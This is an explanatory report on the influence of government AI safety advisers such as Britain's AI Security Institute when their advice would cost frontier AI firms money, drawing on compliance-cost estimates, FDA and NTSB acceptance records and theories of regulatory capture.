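# Do government AI safety advisers keep their influence when safety rules cost firms money?

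## Who the advisers are, what they can decide, and what safety rules cost firms

An AI safety adviser is an expert, panel or public institute that assesses the risks of artificial intelligence for a government but does not make binding rules. Governments began to appoint many such advisers after 2023, when Britain founded the body that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few firms build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These firms are also the incumbents, the established companies that a safety rule would bind, so they would bear most of the cost of following expensive advice.

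In some other industries, the same agency measures a danger and decides what manufacturers must do about it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI with car safety, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. In AI, those two jobs mostly belong to different bodies, so a decision can go against an adviser who has measured the danger well.

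### Four kinds of adviser

Public testing institutes get most of the press coverage. AISI and its American counterpart employ technical staff who examine models directly. In June 2025, when the American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* listed its tasks as evaluating models, negotiating voluntary agreements with companies and working with industry on voluntary standards. It changed its name to CAISSI in autumn 2026. It belongs to the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of AISI's budget.

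A law requires a statutory expert panel to exist, so officials cannot close it unless the law changes. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission selects the experts, who can alert it when a general-purpose model seems to pose a serious risk.

A commissioned group has a task and an end date. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, brought together outside experts on frontier models in 2024, and they delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. President Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from a standing body, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

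The personal adviser depends on one relationship. Jade Leung was the British Prime Minister's Adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back because of personal circumstances (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government said it would appoint a successor "in due course". Leung had also been AISI's chief technology officer, so one person can hold two of these roles at once.

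| Kind of adviser | Who appoints it | Can it compel firms to hand over models or information? | May it publish without permission? | Who takes the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing institute (AISI, CAISSI) | The government that runs it | No; firms give access voluntarily | No legal right; AISI publishes research, CAISSI has stopped | The government on rules; the firm on release, where no rule applies |
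| Statutory expert panel (EU scientific panel) | European Commission | Not by itself; it can ask the Commission to demand information | Members must keep firms' data confidential | European Commission |
| Commissioned group (California working group) | The governor | No | Yes in practice; it issued a draft and a final report | Governor and legislature |
| Personal adviser (Prime Minister's Adviser on AI) | The Prime Minister | No | No; the advice is private | The Prime Minister |

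Some officials who look like advisers don't fit any of the four rows. In October 2026 Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its other leaders. Its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, but several of them also run agencies with powers of their own. A safety adviser can only give advice, which a government can choose to ignore.

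### Testing before release

In testing before release, evaluators try to find out what harm a model could do, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. They also attack its safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to prevent such uses. They aim to find flaws while the developer can still fix them cheaply.

Under the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States, an institute that finds something alarming in a model can do little more than tell the developer and its own government. It cannot block the model's release or insist on access to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access and that only legislation would change this.

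Events in September 2026 showed how much AISI's access to new models depends on that goodwill. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand, although the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Washington reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed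 that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What safety rules cost firms

Voluntary advice costs a firm little until a government turns it into a rule. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) distinguish three kinds of compliance costs: administrative costs (producing and processing paperwork), substantive costs (re-engineering the product to meet a standard), and opportunity costs (the difference between what a firm's resources would have earned in their best use and what they earned after compliance diverted them).

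For frontier developers the costs take six main forms.

- Staff and paperwork. California's law of September 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents to a state office, as the California Legislature's analysis sets out. New York's RAISE Act adds a summary, every three months, of the risks from models that a firm uses internally, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois goes further, with yearly outside audits from 2028 and a 72-hour deadline for reporting some incidents, as described in The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.
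- Delayed release. While a finished model waits for testers or auditors, customers cannot buy it and rivals can catch up. The state laws are mild on this point: Illinois lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, so that duty creates no waiting period.
- Disclosure of secrets. Regulators and the public learn things that competitors would like to know. In the EU these include technical documentation for the regulator and summaries of training data, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. New York lets firms redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.
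- Security spending. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. California's law makes large developers set out how they secure unreleased weights, according to The National Law Review.
- Legal liability. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act the ceiling is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, writes ASIS International, an association of security professionals.
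- Refusal of release. The EU can order a firm to recall a model from the market. In the United States the government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Bloomberg reported. That order came out of a wider crackdown on foreign access to American models, and no safety adviser is known to have recommended it, but it shows that a government can close off most of the world to a product.

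### How large the costs are

Estimates of the paperwork are rough and come mostly from people with a side in the argument. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year and between 280 and 1,600 in each later year. Even the highest figure is little more than one full-time employee's work for a year, though Rinehart is a critic of the act and had reason to look for a large number. He got the figures by asking leading chatbots to read the bill, which is a weak method, and New York amended the bill before enacting it. An earlier piece from the same think tank, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". It also cites an official estimate of 333 hours for an AI reporting rule that the US Bureau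 of Industry and Security had proposed.

The Future Society, which supports regulation, reached a similar result using a different method. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest requirements the EU was then considering would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. For a model that cost $1 billion to build, that is $0.7 million to $13.4 million.

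Those sums look small next to what a frontier developer earns. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If every one of Rinehart's 2,810 hours went to a lawyer at $500 an hour, the total would be $1.4 million, which Anthropic earned in under 25 minutes. The Future Society's upper figure, on the billion-dollar model, equals less than four hours of revenue. Even the penalties look small. The highest Illinois fine equals about 48 minutes of revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3%, applied to Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, would be about $138 million, or a day and a half of revenue at the 2026 rate.

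The cost of delay, by contrast, grows with the firm's sales. A developer whose new model is late can still sell its old ones, so it loses only part of its $90 million a day in revenue. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a 30-day wait costs $270 million in sales, nearly two hundred times the lawyers' bill. Third-quarter revenue was higher, at $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that pace, the same wait costs about $550 million. The one-tenth is only an assumption, but even at a twentieth, which would halve both results, the delay would cost far more than the lawyers. An outright refusal costs the firm whatever the model would have earned for as long as the refusal lasts, so the loss has no natural limit.

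The developer would recover some of the money, since customers who want the model in March may still want it in April, and a month of testing may prevent an expensive accident. Much also depends on whether rivals have to wait too, because customers can switch to them if they don't, whereas an industry-wide delay mostly postpones sales. Anthropic's customers pay according to use and can move their work elsewhere, and thezvi attributes a slower third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with the competition. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

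The comparison could also understate what safety rules cost, because hours of paperwork leave out the cost of meeting the requirements themselves. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality-control requirements in nuclear power added 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. A safety rule that forced developers to rebuild their models to that degree would cost far more than any filing fee. No American state law comes close to requiring this yet.

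Compliance paperwork should get cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of it, including running evaluations, compiling transparency reports and monitoring for incidents. They suggest that legislators could write rules that take effect only once such automation is good enough, but concede that regulation can stay costly even then. Automation would not shorten a required one-month wait, so delays and refusals would make up a growing share of what firms have to fear from safety advice.

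So far the incumbents have spoken well of the advisers. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes a stronger role for the center and a federal law that would override the states' own. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, including its audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But the rules that have passed cost firms little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding versions failed and that the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. A firm can easily welcome an adviser whose recommendations cost it half an hour of revenue. It is unclear whether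 the firm would still welcome that adviser if it recommended holding back a finished model for a month and the government could make the firm comply.

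## What it means for an adviser to have influence

An adviser's influence is the difference between what a government decides with the advice and what it would have decided without it. Suppose a government already plans to make developers wait 10 days between finishing a model and releasing it. Its adviser recommends 30 days, and the government settles on 20. Newspapers will probably report that ministers rejected the advice, but the adviser has added 10 days to the wait. If the adviser had recommended 10 days, ministers would have accepted the advice in full, but it would have had no influence on their decision.

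Nobody can observe what a government would have decided without its adviser. Researchers have to infer it from ministers' earlier promises, early drafts, or what similar governments did without such advice, and the answer often stays unclear. For example, in April 2026 the British government wrote to business leaders to warn them about cyber attacks that use AI. The letter looks like a response to the work of AISI, which had recently found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. But the government might have sent much the same letter without AISI. News of the models' abilities was already public, and the steps the letter recommended, which techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists, are ones businesses should take against ordinary attacks anyway.

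### Signs that are easy to mistake for influence

Access to models is one form of influence. In October 2026, AISI regained its early access to American models, and Narayan, the British AI minister, promised stronger protection against AI threats. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". So AISI could test the models again, but developers did not have to do anything new as a result.

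A large budget doesn't guarantee influence either. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, with about £66 million a year. That money pays for testers and computers, but AISI still did not get early access to every new model in September.

An adviser can get enormous publicity and still change little. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends safety measures, but it cannot order anyone to adopt them. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the media mentioned the board more than 685,000 times that year. Much of the attention went to the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The board finished its investigation a year later and made 50 recommendations. In July 2026 the NTSB credited Congress with real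 progress but said the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious safety gaps behind the collision.

An adviser can also survive for decades without getting its way. The NTSB has existed since 1967. After a derailment in Kentucky in 1980, it asked the railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, to limit how worn a rail can get before its owner must replace it. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, found that the regulator had still set no limit 45 years later.

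### Why governments consult experts they do not follow

Governments often ignore research they have paid for, yet they keep commissioning more. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell argues that governments value expert knowledge for three uses, only one of which is to improve decisions. The usual explanations for why they ignore research are that voters want something else, that officials have no time to digest the findings, or that researchers write reports too abstract to use. Boswell accepts that each has some truth in it, but none explains why governments keep commissioning research.

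In the problem-solving kind of influence, experts supply knowledge that officials lack, and policy changes as a result. After the Washington collision, NTSB investigators concluded that the layout of the airspace around the airport posed an intolerable risk. They issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, and according to the board's annual report, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once.

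Boswell calls another use legitimizing. A government looks competent when it is seen to employ experts, whatever they find. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, Narayan said that it "shows how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That praise depends little on the report's findings and would fit almost any AISI report. He also praised the institute for finding flaws in models before release, which is a problem-solving use, so one report can serve both purposes.

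The remaining use of advice is to back a position already held, which Boswell calls substantiating. In 2020 staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed taking Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, off the market. A panel of outside experts backed withdrawal in 2022. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) gives Makena as an example of how the agency cites supportive votes to strengthen its credibility. The vote helped the FDA defend a position it had already taken two years earlier.

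During the Covid pandemic, Boswell (2020) suggested in *The return of the expert* that the British government was also using expertise as an insurance policy, so that the scientists would take the blame if things went wrong. A government with that motive has good reason to keep its advisers in post and in the news, but hardly any reason to do what they recommend.

Still, advisers can gain some power from a symbolic role. Once a government has told the public that it follows the experts, visibly ignoring them hurts its reputation. For example, the FDA faced a backlash when it approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its panel had voted almost unanimously against the drug. Daval and colleagues describe the fallout as a sign of how much an agency's reputation can suffer when it overrules advisers without adequate justification. Over many years, experts may also change how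 officials think about a problem without winning any particular decision. The sociologist Carol Weiss called this the "enlightenment" function of research, and counts of accepted recommendations don't capture it.

### How often governments take expert advice

Such counts are nevertheless the best numbers available. The most thorough ones come from drug regulation, because the FDA's expert panels vote in public on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and the agency then decides for itself. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compares the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the FDA's final decisions. The agency departed from the advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the panel, and in the rest it was more lenient.

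The FDA's disagreements with its panels don't necessarily show a strong bias toward caution. The panels voted in favour far more often than against, so the FDA had many more chances to be stricter than they were. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that it was stricter after 23% of favourable votes. The reported percentages imply that it was more lenient after roughly 20% of unfavourable votes, which is nearly the same rate.

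Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisers also depends on how long researchers wait before they count its decisions. Daval and colleagues studied prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. One year after a vote on a new drug, the agency had approved 85% of the drugs that panels supported and held back 88% of those they opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the supported drugs but was holding back only 67% of the opposed ones. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting after a year, which helps to explain why they found a stricter agency.

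Votes against a drug matter most for studying advice that costs firms money, because they can keep a product off the market. The FDA eventually approved 20 of the 60 drugs its panels had opposed, and never approved 5 of the 147 they had supported. This fits the idea that the FDA follows advice less often when it costs firms money, but the evidence is weak, because many of the approvals came years after the vote, when new trials may have justified them. Even when the FDA did approve a drug, a negative vote was expensive for its maker, since the median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one.

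Panels rarely voted on new safety measures for drugs already on sale. Daval and colleagues compared 26 such votes with the FDA's decisions and found that the agency followed 23. In the other three cases, it declined to take the step the panel wanted, such as changing the dosage instructions for the painkiller acetaminophen. Three cases are weak evidence. But according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, Zhang and colleagues, whose sample had 27 meetings on safety actions, also found the FDA less willing than its panels to act on safety.

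In transport, the NTSB's record can look excellent or dreadful depending on which recipients and years are counted. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the board has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as "acceptable". Murphy and colleagues, using the board's own data, found that the railway regulator had fully carried out only 5 of the 81 recommendations it received from 2015 to 2024. The larger count includes every kind of recipient, from airlines to state governments, and recipients have had decades to act on most of those recommendations. The railway regulator's spokesman also told the reporters that it was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of its 102 open recommendations. But slow procedures explain only part of the regulator's low rate, because no other regulator in the Department of Transportation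 had so low a rate over the same decade.

Refusals are easy to undercount because a regulator can refuse a recommendation by not acting on it. In 2025 the NTSB closed 36 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard as acceptable and 7 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 84%. That rate excludes another 197 recommendations that were still open at the end of the year with responses the board considered unacceptable.

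Whether a recommendation counts as a success can depend on when it is judged. In 1970 the NTSB first recommended that the railway regulator study automatic braking that would stop a train before a collision. Congress required the technology in 2008, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The recommendation would therefore have counted as a failure in 2007, though it counts as a success today. Over those five decades, more than 300 people died in accidents that the NTSB says the technology would have prevented.

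### What happens when no industry objects

To judge whether firms are to blame for a low acceptance rate, it helps to know how often governments adopt good advice that no firm opposes. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) follows 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message, such as one asking residents to pay an overdue bill. In some trials the team reworded a message the city already sent, but in most the city had sent nothing similar before. The messages were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the cities had cleared legal and political obstacles beforehand.

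The cities adopted the tested message after only 27% of the trials. They adopted 30% of the versions that had produced a clear improvement, only slightly more than the 25% of those that had appeared to make things worse. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending that kind of message. Cities adopted the tested version in 67% of the trials where they had (14 of 21), but in only 12% of those where they had not (6 of 52). DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia, because editing an existing letter is easy, while a new mailing needs someone to organise it every time.

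So a government that ignores most of its experts' recommendations has not necessarily given in to anyone. The railway regulator's rate of 5 in 81 is about half the 12% rate at which cities adopted new mailings, and a national rail rule is far harder to produce than a letter. Most recommendations on frontier AI would also need new laws, staff or procedures, and many would probably stall even if every developer supported them. Showing that firms' costs made the difference requires comparing recommendations that are expensive for firms with cheap ones that were equally new to the government.

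| Advice | What the researchers or the board counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| FDA panels, 376 meetings, 2008–2015 (Zhang and colleagues) | The FDA's final action agreed with the vote | 78% |
| FDA panels on prescription drugs, 298 votes, 2010–2021 (Daval and colleagues) | The FDA's action by November 2022 agreed with the vote | 88% |
| NTSB to all recipients, more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 (NTSB) | The board closed the recommendation as "acceptable" | 82% |
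| NTSB to the railway regulator, 81 recommendations, 2015–2024 (Murphy and colleagues) | The regulator carried it out in full | 6% |
| Behavioural scientists to 30 US cities, 73 trials, 2015–2019 (DellaVigna and colleagues) | The city used the tested message afterwards | 27% |

### Chosen advisers and trimmed advice

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that advisers have influence, because a government chooses its advisers. A minister who appoints only people who share her views will accept nearly everything they recommend, even though they have changed nothing. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the 88% agreement between the panels and the FDA in their study. The panels may have convinced the FDA, they may have predicted what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may have set up the panels to get the answer it wanted. The votes alone cannot show which explanation is right.

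A government also chooses when to consult its advisers. The FDA held 50 meetings of its drug panels in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that panels had reviewed over half of newly approved drugs in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. The FDA's agreement with its panels stayed high throughout, so a researcher who looked only at the acceptance rate would not have noticed that the agency was sidelining them. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, takes the figures as evidence that the agency avoids calling a panel back before a controversial reversal. Daval and colleagues are more cautious, noting that preparing for meetings is expensive and that the pandemic may have disrupted them.

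The other distortion comes from advisers, who may leave out a recommendation because they expect it to be refused, so no refusal is recorded. This is hard to detect from outside. AISI's trends report, for example, contains no policy recommendations, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate for it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that the institute was careful not to present the report as a list of recommendations. That may be caution about what ministers want to hear. It may equally be a sensible division of labour, in which a testing body reports what models can do and leaves policy to politicians.

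Drafts are the best place to look for trimming, because a costly proposal may appear in one version but not the next. Researchers can also compare what advisers recommend in office with what they say after leaving, or with what equally qualified people outside government propose.

### Counting recommendations by what they cost

An ordinary acceptance rate counts every recommendation equally, whether it would require firms to fill in a new form or accept a month's delay. Suppose an adviser makes ten recommendations. The government accepts eight that would cost firms £1 million each and refuses two that would cost £50 million and £42 million. The adviser can truthfully report that the government accepted 80% of the advice, although the accepted recommendations account for only £8 million of the £100 million that all ten would cost firms.

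Cost-weighted acceptance counts each recommendation by what it would cost firms:

cost-weighted acceptance = cost of the accepted recommendations ÷ cost of all recommendations

The accepted recommendations cost £8 million out of £100 million for all ten, or 8%. This is far below the 80% of recommendations accepted because the government takes the adviser's cheap advice and refuses the expensive advice. If it also adopted a weaker version of the £50 million measure that cost firms £25 million, the share by cost would rise to 33%.

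None of the studies in the table weighted its count this way. Cost-weighted acceptance also depends on cost estimates, which firms have a motive to exaggerate. If they persuaded everyone that the £50 million measure would cost £200 million, cost-weighted acceptance would drop from 8% to about 3% without any change in what the government did. An expensive recommendation may also be a bad one. The refused £50 million measure might have prevented hardly any accidents, in which case the government was right to refuse it, so a researcher would want to compare the expected safety gain with the cost.

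Trimming distorts the new measure as much as the old one. If the adviser had foreseen the two refusals and dropped those proposals, both rates would have been 100%, though the policy would have been the same. Cost-weighted acceptance is therefore most useful for assessing advisers who published their recommendations before they knew how the government would react.

### When a government may overrule its experts

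A government can reject advice because it doubts the facts or because it weighs safety against cost differently. Suppose an adviser recommends a 30-day wait before release, which would cost a developer £300 million in sales. The adviser estimates that the wait would lower the chance of a £50 billion accident from 2% to 1%, which is worth £500 million on average. A minister who doubts this estimate and thinks the chance would fall only to 1.8% values the wait at £100 million, so he refuses it. Another minister may accept all the adviser's figures and still refuse, because she gives more weight to a certain loss now than to an accident that will probably never happen.

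Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, based *The Honest Broker* (2007) on this difference. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast largely settles what they should do. People who disagree about abortion disagree about values, and more research won't settle that. Pielke concluded that when people disagree about values, advisers should usually lay out a range of options with their consequences. An adviser who argues for a single option has become an advocate and can expect to lose sometimes.

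There is a democratic case for ministers overruling their expert advisers. Experts know more than ministers about how likely an accident is, but they have no special knowledge of how much money or growth a country should give up to avoid it. The minister also has to think about jobs, prices and hospitals, which are outside the adviser's brief, and voters can remove her, but not the adviser, if they dislike the balance she strikes. On this view, a government that listens to its experts and then decides that a safety measure costs too much is doing what people elected it to do.

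The argument is less persuasive when the people at risk have no vote. AISI told ITPro that the risks from advanced AI "do not stop at national borders". If so, an American president who accepts a risk from a frontier model also accepts it for people in Britain.

A more practical objection is that politicians and experts both disguise disagreements about how much danger is acceptable as disagreements about the science. A minister who refuses the 30-day wait because of its cost would have to tell the public that she accepted an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster to save a company £300 million. She can much more easily say that the science is uncertain. An expert who calls a model "unsafe" combines an estimate of the danger with a personal view of how much danger is acceptable, so a minister who rejects only that view will seem to be denying the science.

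Sheila Jasanoff's study of expert panels at American regulators, including the FDA, gives a reason to think that this confusion is permanent. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she argues that scientists, officials and firms negotiate the line between science and policy, and that each has something to gain from where it falls. If she is right, Pielke's advisers can never provide pure facts. But governments can still reduce the confusion by rule. American air-quality law, for example, forbids the regulator to consider cost when setting health standards.

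A government can most easily defend rejecting advice when it has shown whether it disputes the facts or objects to the cost. If it disputes the facts, it should publish evidence that other experts can check. If it accepts the facts but objects to the cost, it should report the adviser's finding accurately and state whose costs it is avoiding and who will bear the risk. A government that would stop doubting the evidence if the measure cost firms nothing is really objecting to the cost.

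Three cancer drugs in Daval and colleagues' study show how hard it can be to tell a disagreement about facts from one about values. In each case a panel advised the FDA to wait for trial results. The FDA waited before approving a new use of pembrolizumab, so it had facts that the panel had lacked. It approved selinexor and olaparib before the results came in. In those two cases the FDA and the panels had the same incomplete evidence, but they disagreed about whether patients should have to wait for more. That is a judgement about values, even though both sides would have described it in terms of evidence.

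The railway regulator's reasons are harder to classify. Its spokesman said that it planned no immediate action on some of the NTSB's recommendations, generally because officials had found them infeasible or thought that existing rules could deal with the problem. "Infeasible" might mean that no railway could carry out the measure, which engineers can check, or that it would cost railways more than the regulator thinks reasonable. The factual question had an answer for worn rails, at least, because a 1998 study sponsored by the regulator itself found that limits on wear would improve safety. A government is entitled to decide that the improvement isn't worth the price of new rail, but in Murphy and colleagues' account the regulator never decided whether it was.

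## How costs to firms turn into pressure on governments

A long-standing argument in economics and political science predicts that governments will often refuse safety advice that is expensive for firms, even when the advice is good. It doesn't require anyone to take a bribe. It runs in four steps:

1. A safety rule costs a few firms a great deal each, while millions of people each gain a little from it.
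2. The firms organise against the rule, and most of the people who would gain from it do nothing.
3. Governments respond to organised pressure, and they fear losing the investment that firms control.
4. Governments therefore refuse or weaken expensive advice more often than cheap advice of the same quality.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five developers £20 million each and prevent £500 million of harm in Britain, or about £7 per person. Each developer would be willing to pay a lobbyist £1 million to stop the rule. Hardly anyone would give up an evening to campaign for a rule worth £7 to them, especially as they would be just as safe if others campaigned instead.

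In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries acquire from politicians, who need votes and money to stay in office. An organised industry can supply both in return for favourable decisions. Its firms also remember which politicians helped them, whereas a scattered public may not even know that the government made a decision.

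The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in politics, even without lobbying, because firms decide where to build, whom to hire and how much to invest. If they invest less, people lose their jobs and officials lose elections, so officials try to keep firms content before any firm complains. This pressure leaves few traces. A minister who fears that a developer will build its next data centre abroad may drop a proposal without ever discussing it with the developer.

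### Where AI rules fit

Only some rules pit a few firms against a passive public. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted policies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by whether their costs and their benefits are each concentrated or diffuse. He named each of the four combinations, and AI policy has examples of all of them.

| | Benefits go mainly to a few | Benefits are diffuse |
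|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall mainly on a few** | Interest-group politics: publishers and AI developers fight over payment for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: developers must wait 30 days before releasing a model |
| **Costs are diffuse** | Client politics: taxpayers subsidise a developer's data centre | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund a public testing institute |

A testing institute's costs are spread more widely than those of the rules it might recommend. AISI's budget of about £66 million costs each person in Britain roughly £1 a year, and no industry has much reason to fight it. A compulsory wait before release would cost a handful of developers a lot. So a government can fund advisers easily and sincerely, yet still find it hard to act on their advice.

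Wilson thought rules with concentrated costs could pass, but he called their politics "entrepreneurial" because they need someone who can rouse the public and embarrass the opponents, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did before Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. Wilson's table therefore predicts that such rules will be hard to pass and will come in bursts.

### A simple decision rule

The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that a government adopts a rule if

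v × B > k × C

where B is the harm that the rule avoids, v is the share of that harm for which the government earns political credit, C is the cost to firms, and k is the political weight of that cost. The credit share v is usually small because voters rarely notice an accident that didn't happen.

If v is 0.1 and k is 0.6, the government rejects a rule that avoids £500 million of harm and costs firms £100 million, because 0.1 × 500 = 50 is less than 0.6 × 100 = 60. The benefits of this rule are five times its costs, but at these values the government adopts a rule only if the benefits are more than six times the costs.

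If officials then weaken the rule so that it avoids £400 million of harm and costs firms £50 million, the comparison becomes 40 against 30 and the rule passes. The public loses £100 million of protection to save firms £50 million, but the government can announce a new safety law that firms can tolerate. When a weaker version like this is available, the government does better politically by adopting it than by adopting nothing, so the formula predicts that rules will be weakened more often than defeated.

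Weakening a rule makes it acceptable to the government only if the cheap parts of the rule provide most of its benefit. If halving the cost had also halved the benefit, the government would have compared a benefit of 25 with a cost of 30 and refused the weak version too. Voters may also give a weak rule more credit than it deserves, since few of them can tell a strict AI safety law from a mild one with a similar title.

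Nobody can measure v or k directly, so anyone can make the formula fit a past decision by choosing suitable values. The formula is useful only when it makes a prediction that could turn out false, such as which parts of a bill will be removed first. It also treats v as fixed, although a frightening accident could raise it suddenly.

### Firms that gain from rules

Some firms may want the rules that bind them, although the argument assumes that firms oppose such rules. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described this pattern in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers supported them because legal shops were their competitors. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morals.

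Stigler had already found something similar in the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. The limits were officially meant to protect roads and other drivers, but they tended to be looser in states where railways carried freight over long distances, on which lorries were less of a threat to them. This pattern suggests that railways had helped to set limits that cost lorry owners money.

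A rule that costs the industry £100 million could also attract a powerful supporter. Suppose four developers bear the whole cost, while a fifth already meets the standard and gains £30 million in sales from customers who leave its rivals. If the government weighs that gain equally with the others' losses, the net loss is £70 million, and the pressure against the rule falls from 60 points to 0.6 × 70 = 42. That is less than the 50 points of credit, so the full-strength rule passes.

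Citation Needed, a newsletter and tracker of technology firms' political spending, reports that critics suggest Anthropic pushes for policies that would benefit its business. Molly White, the researcher who runs it, said that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic may sincerely want safer AI and also profit from rules that it already follows, so its support for a rule doesn't reveal which motive matters more, though the rule's details can help. A firm that mainly wanted to keep out small rivals would want paperwork that costs every developer the same amount, because that would burden start-ups most. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to keeping out small rivals,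 though it could still help one large developer against another.

### What the AI industry spent on politics

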